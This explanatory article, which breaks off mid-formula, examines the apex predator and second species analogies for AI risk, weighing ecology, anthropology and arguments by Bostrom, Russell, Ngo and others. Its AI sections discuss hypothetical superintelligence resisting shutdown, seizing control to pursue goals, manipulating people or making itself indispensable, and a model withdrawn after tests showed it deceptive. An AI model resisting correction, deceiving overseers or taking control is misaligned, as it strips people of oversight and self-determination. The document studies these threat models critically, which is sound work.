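# The apex predator analogy for humans losing top position to AI

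## What is an apex predator, and are humans one?

The apex predator analogy explains why some people fear advanced AI. Writers who use it argue that humans hold the top position on Earth because they are its most intelligent species, and that a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms humans at almost every cognitive task) could therefore take that position. The name comes from ecology, where "apex predator" has a narrower meaning, and ecologists disagree about whether humans fit it.

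### The top of a food chain

An apex predator is a predator at the top of a food chain, with few or no natural predators of its own. Wolves, lions, orcas and golden eagles are standard examples. To say where an animal stands in a food web, the network of who eats whom, ecologists use its trophic level. Plants and algae make their own food and sit at level 1. A consumer's level is 1 plus the average level of what it eats, and each food counts according to its share of the diet:

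TL = 1 + the sum of (share of each food × trophic level of that food)

A cow eats only plants, so its trophic level is 1 + 1 = 2. An animal that eats 80 percent plants and 20 percent herbivores has a level of 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.2, and one that eats only herbivores has a level of 3. Polar bears and orcas, which eat other predators, reach about 5. Few food chains go much higher, because a consumer on average turns only about a tenth of the energy in its food into tissue, so little energy is left after five or six steps.

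Having no predators and having the highest trophic level usually go together, so the choice of definition makes no difference for most animals, but it matters a great deal for humans. Field ecologists sometimes add conditions. Geng, Mammides and colleagues (2026), in *Human hunters are no substitute for vanishing apex predators*, require a large body, a carnivorous diet, a low population density and numbers that depend mainly on the supply of prey. Humans would fail at least two of these tests, because they number eight billion and live largely on crops.

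Ecologists care about apex predators mostly because of their effects on species lower in the food web. When a predator's effects pass down the web, this is called a trophic cascade. On the Pacific coast of North America, sea otters eat sea urchins and sea urchins eat kelp; where hunters wiped out the otters, the urchins multiplied and the kelp forests shrank. The otter is a keystone species, meaning one whose effect on its ecosystem is out of proportion to its numbers. Many apex predators are keystone species too, but a keystone species can be anywhere in the food chain. Removing a top predator can also lead to mesopredator release, in which smaller predators multiply. When a British trial removed badgers to control cattle tuberculosis, the density of hedgehogs, which badgers both eat and compete with, more than doubled. In some places, however, smaller predators have declined along with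 the top one.

### The wolves of Yellowstone

Yellowstone National Park, in the western United States, is the best-known case. Hunting and trapping had emptied the park of wolves by about 1930. Elk then multiplied and ate down the willows, aspens and cottonwoods along the streams, and the beavers, which depend on willows, largely disappeared. Biologists released 41 wolves there in 1995 and 1996. Niño (2026), in *Yellowstone wolves now number 84, three decades after 41*, puts the population at 84 at the end of 2025. In the popular telling, the wolves thinned the elk and frightened them away from the streams, the willows grew back, and beavers and songbirds followed.

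Ecologists disagree about how much of this the wolves caused. In 2025 Ripple and colleagues reported that the crown volume of the park's willows, roughly the space their branches and leaves fill, had grown by about 1,500 percent. That would make Yellowstone's trophic cascade one of the strongest in the world. In IFLScience's *Yellowstone's wolves and the controversy racking ecologists right now*, Ripple defends crown volume as an ecologically meaningful measure of plant recovery. MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade* that the number does not support that conclusion. Ripple's team had calculated volume from plant height, using a model the critics call tautological, and had compared plots that did not match, so differences between places could be mistaken for growth over time. Another reason to doubt the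 strong claim is that Hobbs and colleagues, who gathered the willow data over two decades of field experiments, found only weak effects in them, as SciTechDaily notes.

The quarrel has since spread to aspens. Painter and colleagues cite a 152-fold increase in the density of saplings. MacNulty's team replies, in a paper that ScienceAlert covered in June 2026, that this substantially overstates the cascade. (A multiple that large also depends on how few saplings stood there at the start.)

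The wolves' effect is hard to isolate, partly because other things changed too. Grizzly bears and cougars increased over the same years, and people shoot elk from the northern herd when it moves out of the park into Montana. After the beavers and their dams had gone, the streams ran faster and cut deeper beds, and the water table dropped out of reach of the willows. In one field experiment, willows fenced off from elk recovered only where the researchers had also built artificial beaver dams. The wolves probably helped some plants in some places, but much of the northern range is still grassland thirty years after their return, so putting a top predator back does not necessarily undo the effects of removing it.

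### What humans eat

Bonhommeau, Dubroca and colleagues (2013) were the first to calculate a trophic level for humanity, in *Eating up the world's food web and the human trophic level*. They took United Nations figures on food supply in 176 countries from 1961 to 2009, looked up a trophic level for each kind of food, and averaged by weight. The global median for 2009, weighted by population, was 2.21, about the same as a pig or an anchovy. A diet of 79 percent plants and 21 percent herbivores would give that level. "We are closer to herbivore than carnivore," Bonhommeau remarked in Scientific American. Burundi, where 96.7 percent of the diet came from plants, had the lowest level at 2.04. Iceland, where meat and fish made up half of the diet, had a level of 2.57. The global figure had risen by 3 percent since 1961, mainly because people in China and India were eating more meat.

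This average covers a very wide range of diets. Someone eating a traditional Inuit diet, made up mostly of seal, would have a trophic level of nearly 5. *Humans are apex predators*, a 2014 letter by Peter Roopnarine, makes a related objection. People's trophic level is bound to be low on land, where they eat crops and plant-eating livestock, but at sea they take mainly predatory fish. Roopnarine calculated a human trophic level of 4.65 for a Caribbean coral reef and 4.5 for the Benguela system, the cold and heavily fished waters off southern Africa. Even on the reef, humans ranked below the blacktip shark on a related measure, the network trophic level, with 4.27 against the shark's 4.8.

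In *Reply to Roopnarine* (2014), Nieblas, Bonhommeau and colleagues accept that a human trophic level based on what fishing fleets extract would be much higher than 2.21. They doubt that this is the right number, because predators generally eat what they kill and a fishing crew does not eat its whole catch. They also concede that if "apex predator" just means an animal without predators, humans could qualify whatever they eat. They prefer the more common definition, which is based on trophic level and excludes humans.

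Much of this disagreement is about what "apex predator" means. The figure of 2.21 seems to describe humanity's diet fairly, and Roopnarine's figures are a fair description of a fishery if one treats the fishery as a predator.

Farms and fishing fleets complicate both calculations, so it helps to look at people who caught and ate their own food. In *The roles and impacts of human hunter-gatherers*, Dunne, Maschner and colleagues (2016) reconstructed two marine food webs around the Sanak Islands in Alaska, where Aleut people lived for about 7,000 years. They used field surveys, published records, ancient refuse heaps and interviews. The Aleut stood at level 2.98 in the shore web and 3.98 in the web of the nearby sea, both about one level below the top. Yet in the nearby sea they ate 122 of the 513 kinds of organism recorded there, from seaweed to sea lions and salmon sharks. Only the Pacific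 cod, with 124, had a broader diet. About 95 percent of the organisms in each web were within two feeding links of humans.

People who eat at every level of a food web feed on many species, but their average trophic level falls somewhere in the middle. Trophic level is therefore a poor guide to how much of an ecosystem a species can affect. The Aleut do not seem to have driven any species on Sanak to long-term extinction. But when Dunne and colleagues added a similar generalist to simulated food webs of about 41 species, roughly four species died out on average. The number rose to about eight if the generalist fed on half of its prey more heavily than its body size would predict, as a hunter with boats and spears can.

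Human diets may once have been much closer to a wolf's. In *The evolution of the human trophic level during the Pleistocene* (2021), Ben-Dor, Sirtoli and Barkai argue that the human lineage climbed from a low trophic level to a high, carnivorous one, peaking with *Homo erectus*. That trend reversed late in the Stone Age, ending with farming. They draw on 25 kinds of evidence from physiology, genetics, archaeology and zoology. Human stomachs, for example, are very acidic, with a pH of about 1.5, compared with an average of 2.2 in carnivores and 2.9 in omnivores. Humans also carry far more fat than chimpanzees. Among the Hadza, present-day hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men have enough fat to fast for three weeks and women for six. Such reserves would have helped earlier humans survive between large kills. Tel Aviv University's statement on the research, *Got Beef?*, describes humans as having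 been apex predators for about two million years.

The evidence is indirect, and some of it can be read another way. Acidic stomachs protect against germs in rotten meat, and the biologists who compiled the acidity figures took them as a sign that early humans scavenged more than people had thought. Ben-Dor and colleagues reply that a group that killed an elephant or a bison would have eaten it for days or weeks and needed the same protection. That is plausible, but adaptations to eating meat don't show that humans had no predators. Even if the argument is entirely right, humans were highest in the food web when they had far less power over the rest of nature than they have now.

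### What humans kill

Measures of killing give a much clearer picture than measures of diet. In *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023) examined International Union for Conservation of Nature records on 46,755 vertebrate species and found that people hunt, fish or collect 14,663 of them, or 31 percent. They also compared humans with 19 other predators, including the jaguar and the bigeye tuna, counting only the prey that people take within each predator's range. Humans exploited between 5 and 300 times as many species as these predators did, including all of the jaguar's prey species.

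Darimont and colleagues count any removal of an animal from the wild as predation, including live capture for the pet trade, because they reason that the wild population loses the animal either way. This raises the human count, since on land more of the exploited species end up as pets than as food. Counting only food species lowers the range to between 4 and 122 times, which is still a large gap. The records list human use as a threat for 39 percent of the species that people use.

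Humans also kill their prey at much higher rates than other predators do, so some ecologists call them a "super predator". *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer* (McGann, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in and around South Africa's Kruger National Park. Researchers played recordings to 19 species of mammal, including elephants, rhinoceroses, leopards and giraffes. On average, the animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from the sounds of lions, and 95 percent of the species either ran more often or fled faster when they heard people.

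McGann and colleagues ran their own version on a sheep farm in Tasmania. At each of 13 sites, a motion-triggered camera set off a ten-second recording whenever an animal came near. The recordings were of people talking calmly, dogs barking, Tasmanian devils snarling, wolves howling or, as a harmless control, sheep bleating. Kangaroos, wallabies, pademelons and possums fled from human voices in 44.3 percent of trials and from dogs, the next most frightening sound, in 18.6 percent. Fallow deer, which Europeans introduced to Australia, also ran from people, but no more than from the other predators. Hunters and farmers shoot all five species on that property, so a population that nobody hunts might react less. Similar results in Kruger and in trials in Asia, Europe and North America make it unlikely that the finding is specific to one farm.

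Humans do not necessarily fill the ecological role of the predators they displace. Geng and colleagues tested that idea with 400 camera sites in the forests of Xishuangbanna, in southwestern China. They compared 21 sites where cameras had caught armed hunters with 65 similar sites that had dholes (a wild dog), clouded leopards or Asian golden cats. The sites with wild predators held 33 percent more species. Prey also stayed away longer after a hunter had passed than after any of the three predators, up to 2.6 times as long. The sample of hunter sites was small, and although the researchers matched sites for terrain, tree cover and distance from roads, they could not rule out that leopards go where there is more to eat. The study is therefore better evidence that hunters and wild predators are found among different animal communities than that either causes the difference.

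*The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales* (Hatton, Heneghan and colleagues, 2021) estimated the total mass of sea life in each size class, where each class covers a tenfold range of body weight. Before industrial fishing and whaling, most classes held roughly the same amount, about a billion tonnes. The largest have lost nearly 90 percent of theirs since 1800. The paper concludes that humans removed the ocean's top predators, its big fish and whales, without taking over their role. The missing animals would have consumed up to 14 billion tonnes of biomass a year, while fishing yields about 0.1 billion. The early figures come from models and historical reconstructions and are considerably uncertain, but the errors would have to be enormous to close a gap of more than a hundredfold.

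Humans are at the top of the food web because of the range of other species they affect and their power to kill. Their diet does not clearly put them there. The analogy with AI relies on this kind of dominance, because a computer program doesn't eat and so has no trophic level.

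## How does the argument get from human dominance to AI risk?

Behind the image of a lost top position is the second species argument: AI more capable than humans would be to us what we are to other animals, and would end our control of the future. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart broke it into premises in 2024, in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future.) Slightly rearranged, their version goes like this:

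1. Humans dominate other animals. Where the two want different things, such as the same piece of land, humans tend to get their way.
2. Humans dominate because they have superior cognitive abilities.
3. AI will come to have cognitive abilities superior to those of humans.
4. So humans will lose control of the future.
5. The future will then lose most of its value.

The first three steps are empirical claims, and some are better supported than others. Step 1 is hard to dispute, given how many species people exploit and how fast they kill. Step 2 is a claim about causes, and critics doubt that the intelligence of individual humans explains human dominance. Step 3 is a forecast, and later developments have supported it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, thought that general-purpose AI was not close and would take several conceptual breakthroughs. Four years later,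 the economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, cited AI that wins gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solves open mathematical problems on its own. Smith expected humans to lose first place within a couple of years, if they had not lost it already.

"Superior cognitive abilities" is a vague phrase, though. AI Impacts notes that a calculator is better at sums than any person but does not dominate people. Russell rejects a single scale of machine intelligence, because a chess program plans very well but remembers nothing, while a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan. On this view, AI will not overtake humans at a single moment. That is not very reassuring, because Russell also expects that any system as general as a person would already be far ahead in many areas.

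Step 4 is an inference from a single case. Only one species has ever dominated the planet in this way, so nobody can check whether greater intelligence reliably produces dominance.

Step 5 does not follow without a premise missing from the list, which is that the AI will have goals of its own and that its pursuit of them will conflict with what humans value. If an AI outdid people at everything but wanted exactly what they would want for themselves, the first four steps could all be true and the future could still be very good. Much of the difference between the better-known versions of the argument is in how they deal with this premise.

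### Why chimpanzees never switched humanity off

The worry about AI is older than the comparison with animals. Russell quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted that machines would outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later added the comparison in the preface to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he observed that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on the gorillas (cited in Cocke, 2026, *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*).

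Bostrom explained the reasoning behind this in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, by comparing Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 symbols, with the physicist Ed Witten. Their brains are similar, but Witten's is somewhat larger and perhaps wired a little differently. Only about 250,000 generations separate the two from their common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take longer than that to evolve. Fairly minor changes must therefore have taken our lineage from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles, and a further change in the system that does the thinking could have just as large an effect.

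Bostrom doubts that the obvious response, turning a dangerous machine off, would work. He asks, "why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity"? They had reasons to, and humans are easy enough to kill. But humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be better at that than we are. People might also come to depend on the system, as they do on the internet, which has no obvious off switch.

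The answer works well against anyone who plans to wait and see, but less well against people who plan ahead, because AI companies design AI, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans. Russell's version gives this difference more weight. *Human Compatible* (2019) introduced the "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines much more intelligent than they are. Gorillas, Russell told the NZ Herald, have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". By calling this a problem, Russell leaves open the possibility of a solution.

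Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective, which gives it a reason to resist anyone who would stop it. Russell proposes that they instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from what people do. For such a machine, a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that something has gone wrong, so stopping serves its purpose. In the mathematical model, the machine never does worse on average by letting people switch it off. Russell admits that the proposal has large gaps. People often act against their own preferences, which makes those preferences hard to learn from their behavior, and nothing prevents someone reckless from deploying a machine with a fixed objective.

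### What would the AI want?

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight. He concluded that the best hope was for humans and machines to merge, whether through electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot. Altman assumed, without giving a reason, that an AI would want to be dominant, but it need not share a desire that evolution gave to animals.

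Bostrom needs a weaker assumption. Suppose people ask a superintelligence to solve a hard mathematical problem. The surest way might be to turn the whole planet into a computer, and since humans could interfere, the AI would have a reason to stop them first. The AI in this example has no wish to rule anyone. Bostrom calls such cases cartoon examples, but they illustrate the serious claim that high intelligence does not guarantee goals that humans would find worthwhile, and that control over the world is useful for very many goals.

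Russell blames the people who write the objectives. Like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, they get exactly what they ask for. Russell has since become more doubtful about the usual remedy of aligning AI with human goals. He gave the interview behind The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* just after OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, which tests had shown to be deceptive. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regrets using the term "value alignment" in 2014. It led people to think that safety requires machines that know exactly what we want, and he considers such knowledge unattainable.

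The most careful statement is by Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, who also gave the second species argument its name. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of things humans can.) If AIs become better than us at the tasks by which we control the world, and don't want to obey us, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo defends four claims, each of which he thinks has a significant chance of coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

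- People will build superintelligent AIs.
- These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will be misaligned with ours, meaning that they aim at outcomes we would not want.
- They will gain control of humanity's future.

Of the four claims, Ngo is most confident that superintelligence will come, and next most confident that misaligned agents would gain control. He is less confident in the two claims about goals. He doubts that the AIs' goals would be misaligned less than he doubts that the AIs will be goal-directed agents at all. Because the argument needs all four claims, doubts about each one add up. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it (a number chosen only for illustration), the chance of all four would be about 41 percent.

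Ngo also says that humans needed a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", as well as intelligence, to succeed, a point the shorter versions leave out. If that is right, the comparison with other species applies only to AIs that have some drive of their own, and the premise about goals would be part of step 4 as well as step 5.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version in the opening essay of his 2024 series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Its only premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight" and uses it as an intuition pump when he has time for only two sentences. Given a little longer, he might add that if superintelligent AIs end up with goals that conflict with human interests, we won't be able to stop them. Most of the remaining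 work is to establish whether AIs would end up with such goals, a question Carlsmith has since turned to, for instance in a 2025 talk on giving AIs safe motivations.

None of these versions requires an AI to be conscious or alive. This matters because Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, calls AIs "beings", a word critics have attacked. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's reply that researchers are building "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of real beings. Lichtenberg thinks that if Marcus is right, much of the urgency disappears. That seems mistaken, since Russell says the danger does not depend on machines becoming conscious. A highly competent system with a badly chosen objective is enough, in his view.

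### Chickens and tigers

Most people encounter the argument as an image. In RNZ's *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025), Hinton advises anyone who wonders how it feels to live under a higher "apex intelligence" to "ask a chicken". The line conveys helplessness well, but it does not match Hinton's own fear very well. People keep billions of chickens because they want the meat and eggs, whereas Hinton worried in the same interview that humans would "no longer be needed".

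Hinton also asks how often a less smart thing controls a much smarter one. Babies and their mothers are at least one good example. Babies get their mothers to do a great deal for them because of what mothers want. Hinton seems to accept this, since Lichtenberg also reports Hinton's proposal that companies give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would want to protect people.

Smith's pet rabbit once bit him on the finger by accident. A tiger would have killed him, and Smith argues that this is why people keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are. With AI, "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger". The tiger need not be hostile, because an accident is enough. As evidence about intelligence, though, the comparison favors people over the tiger, because people keep tigers in zoos even though tigers are far stronger.

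Other writers use different animals in the analogy. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, expects a superintelligence to have about as much regard for us as we have for ants or spiders. The missing premise is about how much regard a more capable AI would have for humans, and a writer who chooses an animal has more or less assumed the answer.

### Smarter, more powerful, more dangerous

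All these images combine three claims: that AI would be smarter than humans, that it would hold power over them, and that it would harm them. In a SlashGear headline from August 2026, an engineer who helped create AI says "we're toast" if it gets smarter than humans, which goes straight from the first claim to the third. According to the milder summary under the headline, AI could become dangerous if left unchecked.

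The step from "smarter" to "more powerful" often depends on a change in what "intelligence" means. Magnus Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, warns that some writers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, then go back to using the word for cognitive ability. Bostrom and Russell both use roughly this broad definition, and Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. On such definitions, a superintelligence would be powerful almost by definition, but exam results alone would not show that an AI is superintelligent. The olympiad medals Smith cites are evidence of cognitive ability. His observation that AI agents are taking over software engineering is better evidence of the ability to achieve goals, because it concerns what AI gets done in the world.

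Power can also come without greater intelligence. Huxiu's *迎接被深度"去权"的未来* (2026), a Chinese essay on the "deep disempowerment" of humanity, compares people facing AI with Native Americans facing European conquest. The Europeans were the same species and no more intelligent, but they had guns and ships, and they carried diseases to which Native Americans had no immunity. So the comparison is a reasonable warning about losing power, but it doesn't support the idea that power goes to the smartest.

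Some people who build AI accept that it will take power from humans without accepting the argument's separate step from power to harm. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. The employee did not want this, but thought it much better than what he feared most, "that we might all die". Whether benevolent rule is harmful depends on how much a person values self-determination. Step 5 of the argument assumes that losing control means losing most of what is valuable, and someone who would be content under a kind ruler can reject that assumption.

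Even a hostile AI would not have to kill anyone. Kornetzke (2026) points out in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* that a superintelligence in conflict with humans could negotiate, deter them, manipulate them, make itself indispensable or leave for the rest of the Solar System. This is a fair objection to assuming that extermination is inevitable. It is weaker evidence that humans would keep control, because an AI that had manipulated people or made itself indispensable would already have taken much of that control.

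### What the word "predator" adds

Bostrom, Altman, Russell and Ngo write about chimpanzees, gorillas or a second species, and none of them bases the argument on predation. Hinton uses the phrase "apex intelligence". The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who rejects these fears, says humans will remain the "apex species".

Carlsmith's essay comes closest to comparing AI to a real predator. It retells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska before one killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. Carlsmith uses the story mainly to warn against mistaking an alien mind for a friend. A man who helped clean up the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith says AI systems will wear human costumes, because companies train them to seem like us.

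A predator kills other animals to live, so calling AI a predator assumes the missing premise about its goals without arguing for it. The word also describes the wrong relation between AI and humans. In Altman's version they are competitors, and in Bostrom's and Russell's the harm to humans is a side effect, as when people clear a forest for farmland and the animals in it die. The word can also make the danger look smaller than these writers think it is. A predator needs some of its prey to survive, since wolves that ate every elk in their range would soon go hungry, but a superintelligence might need nothing from humans.

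## Did intelligence put humans on top?

The second species argument assumes that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent. The usual evidence is that humans are smarter than chimpanzees and have complete power over them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is a sample of one and looks for other places where animals of different intelligence live side by side. Chimpanzees, for example, share parts of Africa with lions and leopards. They don't remake the landscape to suit themselves, and when they meet the big cats, the cats fairly often kill them.

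If intelligence generally led to dominance, one might expect smarter animals to be safe from less smart ones, or the smartest animal in each area to control the ecosystem. The writer, who admits to being no expert, knows of no such pattern. AI Impacts adds that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not clearly dominated them. Chimpanzees and leopards are a better example, because chimpanzees have strong reasons to get rid of leopards and have not managed it, whereas elephants and moths hardly compete for anything. A species may not need a brain to transform the planet, since plants may have helped cause the Late Devonian extinction.

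One comment under the post uses game theory to explain why the more intelligent side may not win. In the Hawk-Dove game, animals compete for something worth V. Hawks always fight, doves give way, and a hawk that loses to another hawk suffers an injury of severity C. If C is larger than V, neither type takes over, and the share of hawks settles at V/C. If V is 2 and C is 10, for example, a fifth of the animals are hawks. The same game describes two drivers speeding toward each other. The driver who visibly cannot swerve may win, and that takes no intelligence. But the model applies to rivals who can badly hurt each other. Chimpanzees cannot badly hurt humanity, so the model does little to explain why humans are so far ahead of them.

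The post concludes that a qualitative divide separates humans from other animals. Animals on the smarter side win against those on the other side, while differences in intelligence among the rest matter much less. A similar divide might separate humans from AI, but the writer considers this an open question and has seen no reason to be, say, 90 percent confident of it. This weakens the argument without refuting it. An AI much smarter than humans would also be much more powerful if power rose smoothly with intelligence. But if power comes from crossing a divide, as humans already have, there may be no further divide for a smarter AI to cross. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on what the divide consists of. Commenters suggest better weapons, food storage and large-scale cooperation. The most developed answer is cumulative culture.

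### Why clever explorers starved

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people pass on and add to over generations, beyond what one individual could invent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that it explains why humans succeed. He made an earlier version of the argument with Boyd and Richerson in *The cultural niche* (2011). Psychologists such as Steven Pinker argue instead that humans succeed because they can reason about cause and effect, and so can invent tools, traps and poisons as they need them. Boyd and colleagues agree that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but they deny that anyone is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even a single habitat.

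On their account, people copy techniques from others, often without knowing why the techniques work, and they prefer to copy whoever seems successful. Now and then someone makes a small improvement or a lucky mistake, others copy it, and the next generation starts from the better version. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains how this lets a population of people with fairly modest intelligence produce things that no single genius could invent.

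Sometimes individual cleverness even does harm. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible through long leaching and toasting. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste still cause serious harm over the years, so a clever cook who skipped a step would not notice the damage for a long time.

Henrich and his colleagues draw much of their evidence from lost explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Central Inuit have lived for at least 700 years, according to Boyd, in *Culture*. The Inuit there made layered caribou-skin clothing, burned seal fat in stone lamps and speared seals at their breathing holes. The Norwegian explorer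 Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned these skills from the Netsilik people, and survived. In 1854 a party of 27 Americans in Panama's rainforest ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. They broke their only fishhook and could not make another, and six died before a British survey team arrived with Cuna guides.

Franklin's case is somewhat less clear than it looks, because Inuit skills might not have fed 129 men at once. Boyd and colleagues themselves call the area unproductive even by Arctic standards, and the Inuit lived there in small groups. Amundsen had only six companions.

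Their other main case, the Polar Inuit, is harder to dismiss. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed the older and more knowledgeable members of this isolated group in northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but could not make them. For about 40 years they could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish that filled their streams. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 with the missing tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. Their numbers, which had been falling, began to rise, though their intelligence presumably had not changed.

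The size of a group and the contact between its members should therefore matter as well as their intelligence. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested this with a computer game in which people and learning bots built virtual artefacts. The players' ability to reason mattered a good deal, but groups built more complex artefacts than any isolated player could in the same time. Groups did best when they were large and partially connected, and when their members could easily learn from one another.

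All this evidence compares humans with other humans. It shows that individual intelligence is not enough but does not show that intelligence is unnecessary, since a chimpanzee that spent two winters with the Netsilik would not have learned to sew a parka.

### What toddlers can do that apes cannot

To find out what sets humans apart before school and writing have shaped them, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and understanding simple causes. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, guessing what a person was trying to do, and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. The percentages of correct responses were:

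| | All physical tasks | All social tasks | Learning from a demonstration | Using a stick to get a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 68 | 74 | 86 | 23 |
| Chimpanzees | 68 | 36 | 10 | 74 |
| Orangutans | 59 | 33 | 7 | 38 |

The children did as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and far better on the social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, and that most other adult human abilities develop from these skills.

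The result for physical tasks is less secure than the one for social tasks. The children outscored the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes, so the researchers concede that the human specialty may be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average and mostly grown, while the toddlers' brains still had a lot of growing to do, so a tie between them does not mean that adults of the two species have equal general intelligence. The tests may also be too coarse. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on them as apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the same of ravens. It seems safe to say that small children are exceptionally good at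 learning from people, but it is much less clear whether they are otherwise no smarter than chimpanzees.

The cultural account is compatible with the premise that intelligence put humans on top, because learning from others is itself a cognitive ability. But it changes which abilities matter, and it attributes much of human power to what people have built up together rather than to individual minds.

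### How long have humans been powerful?

David Chapman makes a historical objection in the online book *Better without AI*, which a comment on the LessWrong post quotes. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution and without any rise in innate intelligence.

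The extinction of large mammals suggests that Chapman puts the change too late. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, according to Boyd and colleagues, and its giant marsupials, such as the rhinoceros-sized *Diprotodon*, died out between roughly 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. People had nearly reached the southern tip of South America by 13,000 years ago. Most of the mammoths, mastodons, giant ground sloths and saber-toothed cats of the Americas disappeared between about 13,000 and 11,000 years ago. If Stone Age hunters caused these extinctions, they had a power over other species long before farming that chimpanzees have never had.

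Some scientists blame the climate instead. The American extinctions came as the last ice age was ending, when sharp temperature swings changed the vegetation that large grazers ate. In Australia the suspected cause is drought, but uncertain dates make it hard to tell whether people or dry conditions came first. The main problem with a purely climatic explanation is that many of these species had survived earlier ice ages and thaws.

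Extinctions on islands also suggest that people were responsible. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after they vanished from the mainland. New Zealand's moa, giant flightless birds, died out within a couple of centuries of the first Polynesian settlement in about 1300 CE, with no comparable change in climate. But those settlers had gardens and ocean-going canoes, so they are an imperfect guide to what hunters could do 45,000 years ago. A mixture of hunting and climate change seems the most likely explanation for the extinctions in the Americas.

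Even leaving aside the extinctions, "no more powerful than chimpanzees" is too strong. Neanderthals and other early humans lived across Africa and the temperate parts of southern Eurasia, while chimpanzees have stayed in the forests and woodlands of tropical Africa. If Ben-Dor and colleagues are right that humans hunted big game for two million years, Chapman's dates are off by far more. But our species is about 300,000 years old, and the extinctions fall in the last sixth of that time. Humans have also gained most of their present power since then, though their brains have stayed much the same.

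Human ancestors may have shifted in steps from an ape-like life to that of hunter-gatherers, who move between camps and cooperate with people they are not related to (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022, *The origins of human cumulative culture*). On this view, the way people lived together helped culture accumulate.

### Can the step happen twice?

If culture made humans powerful, the comparison with AI changes. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that humans moved from zero to one, a step nobody can repeat. Humans have symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology, while chimpanzees have neither. An AI could improve on human science or harvest more energy, but these would be differences of degree. Humans could also understand a good deal about such an AI through physics, economics and game theory, whereas chimpanzees understand nothing of human science. A commenter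 on the LessWrong post argues more bluntly that a species either accumulates culture or does not, so the only remaining difference is speed.

Vinding supports this with chess ratings, which suggest to him that the best humans are already fairly close to the limit. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3600. The gap above the best human is therefore much smaller than the gap below. But a rating gap translates into results by a formula:

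expected score of the weaker player = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

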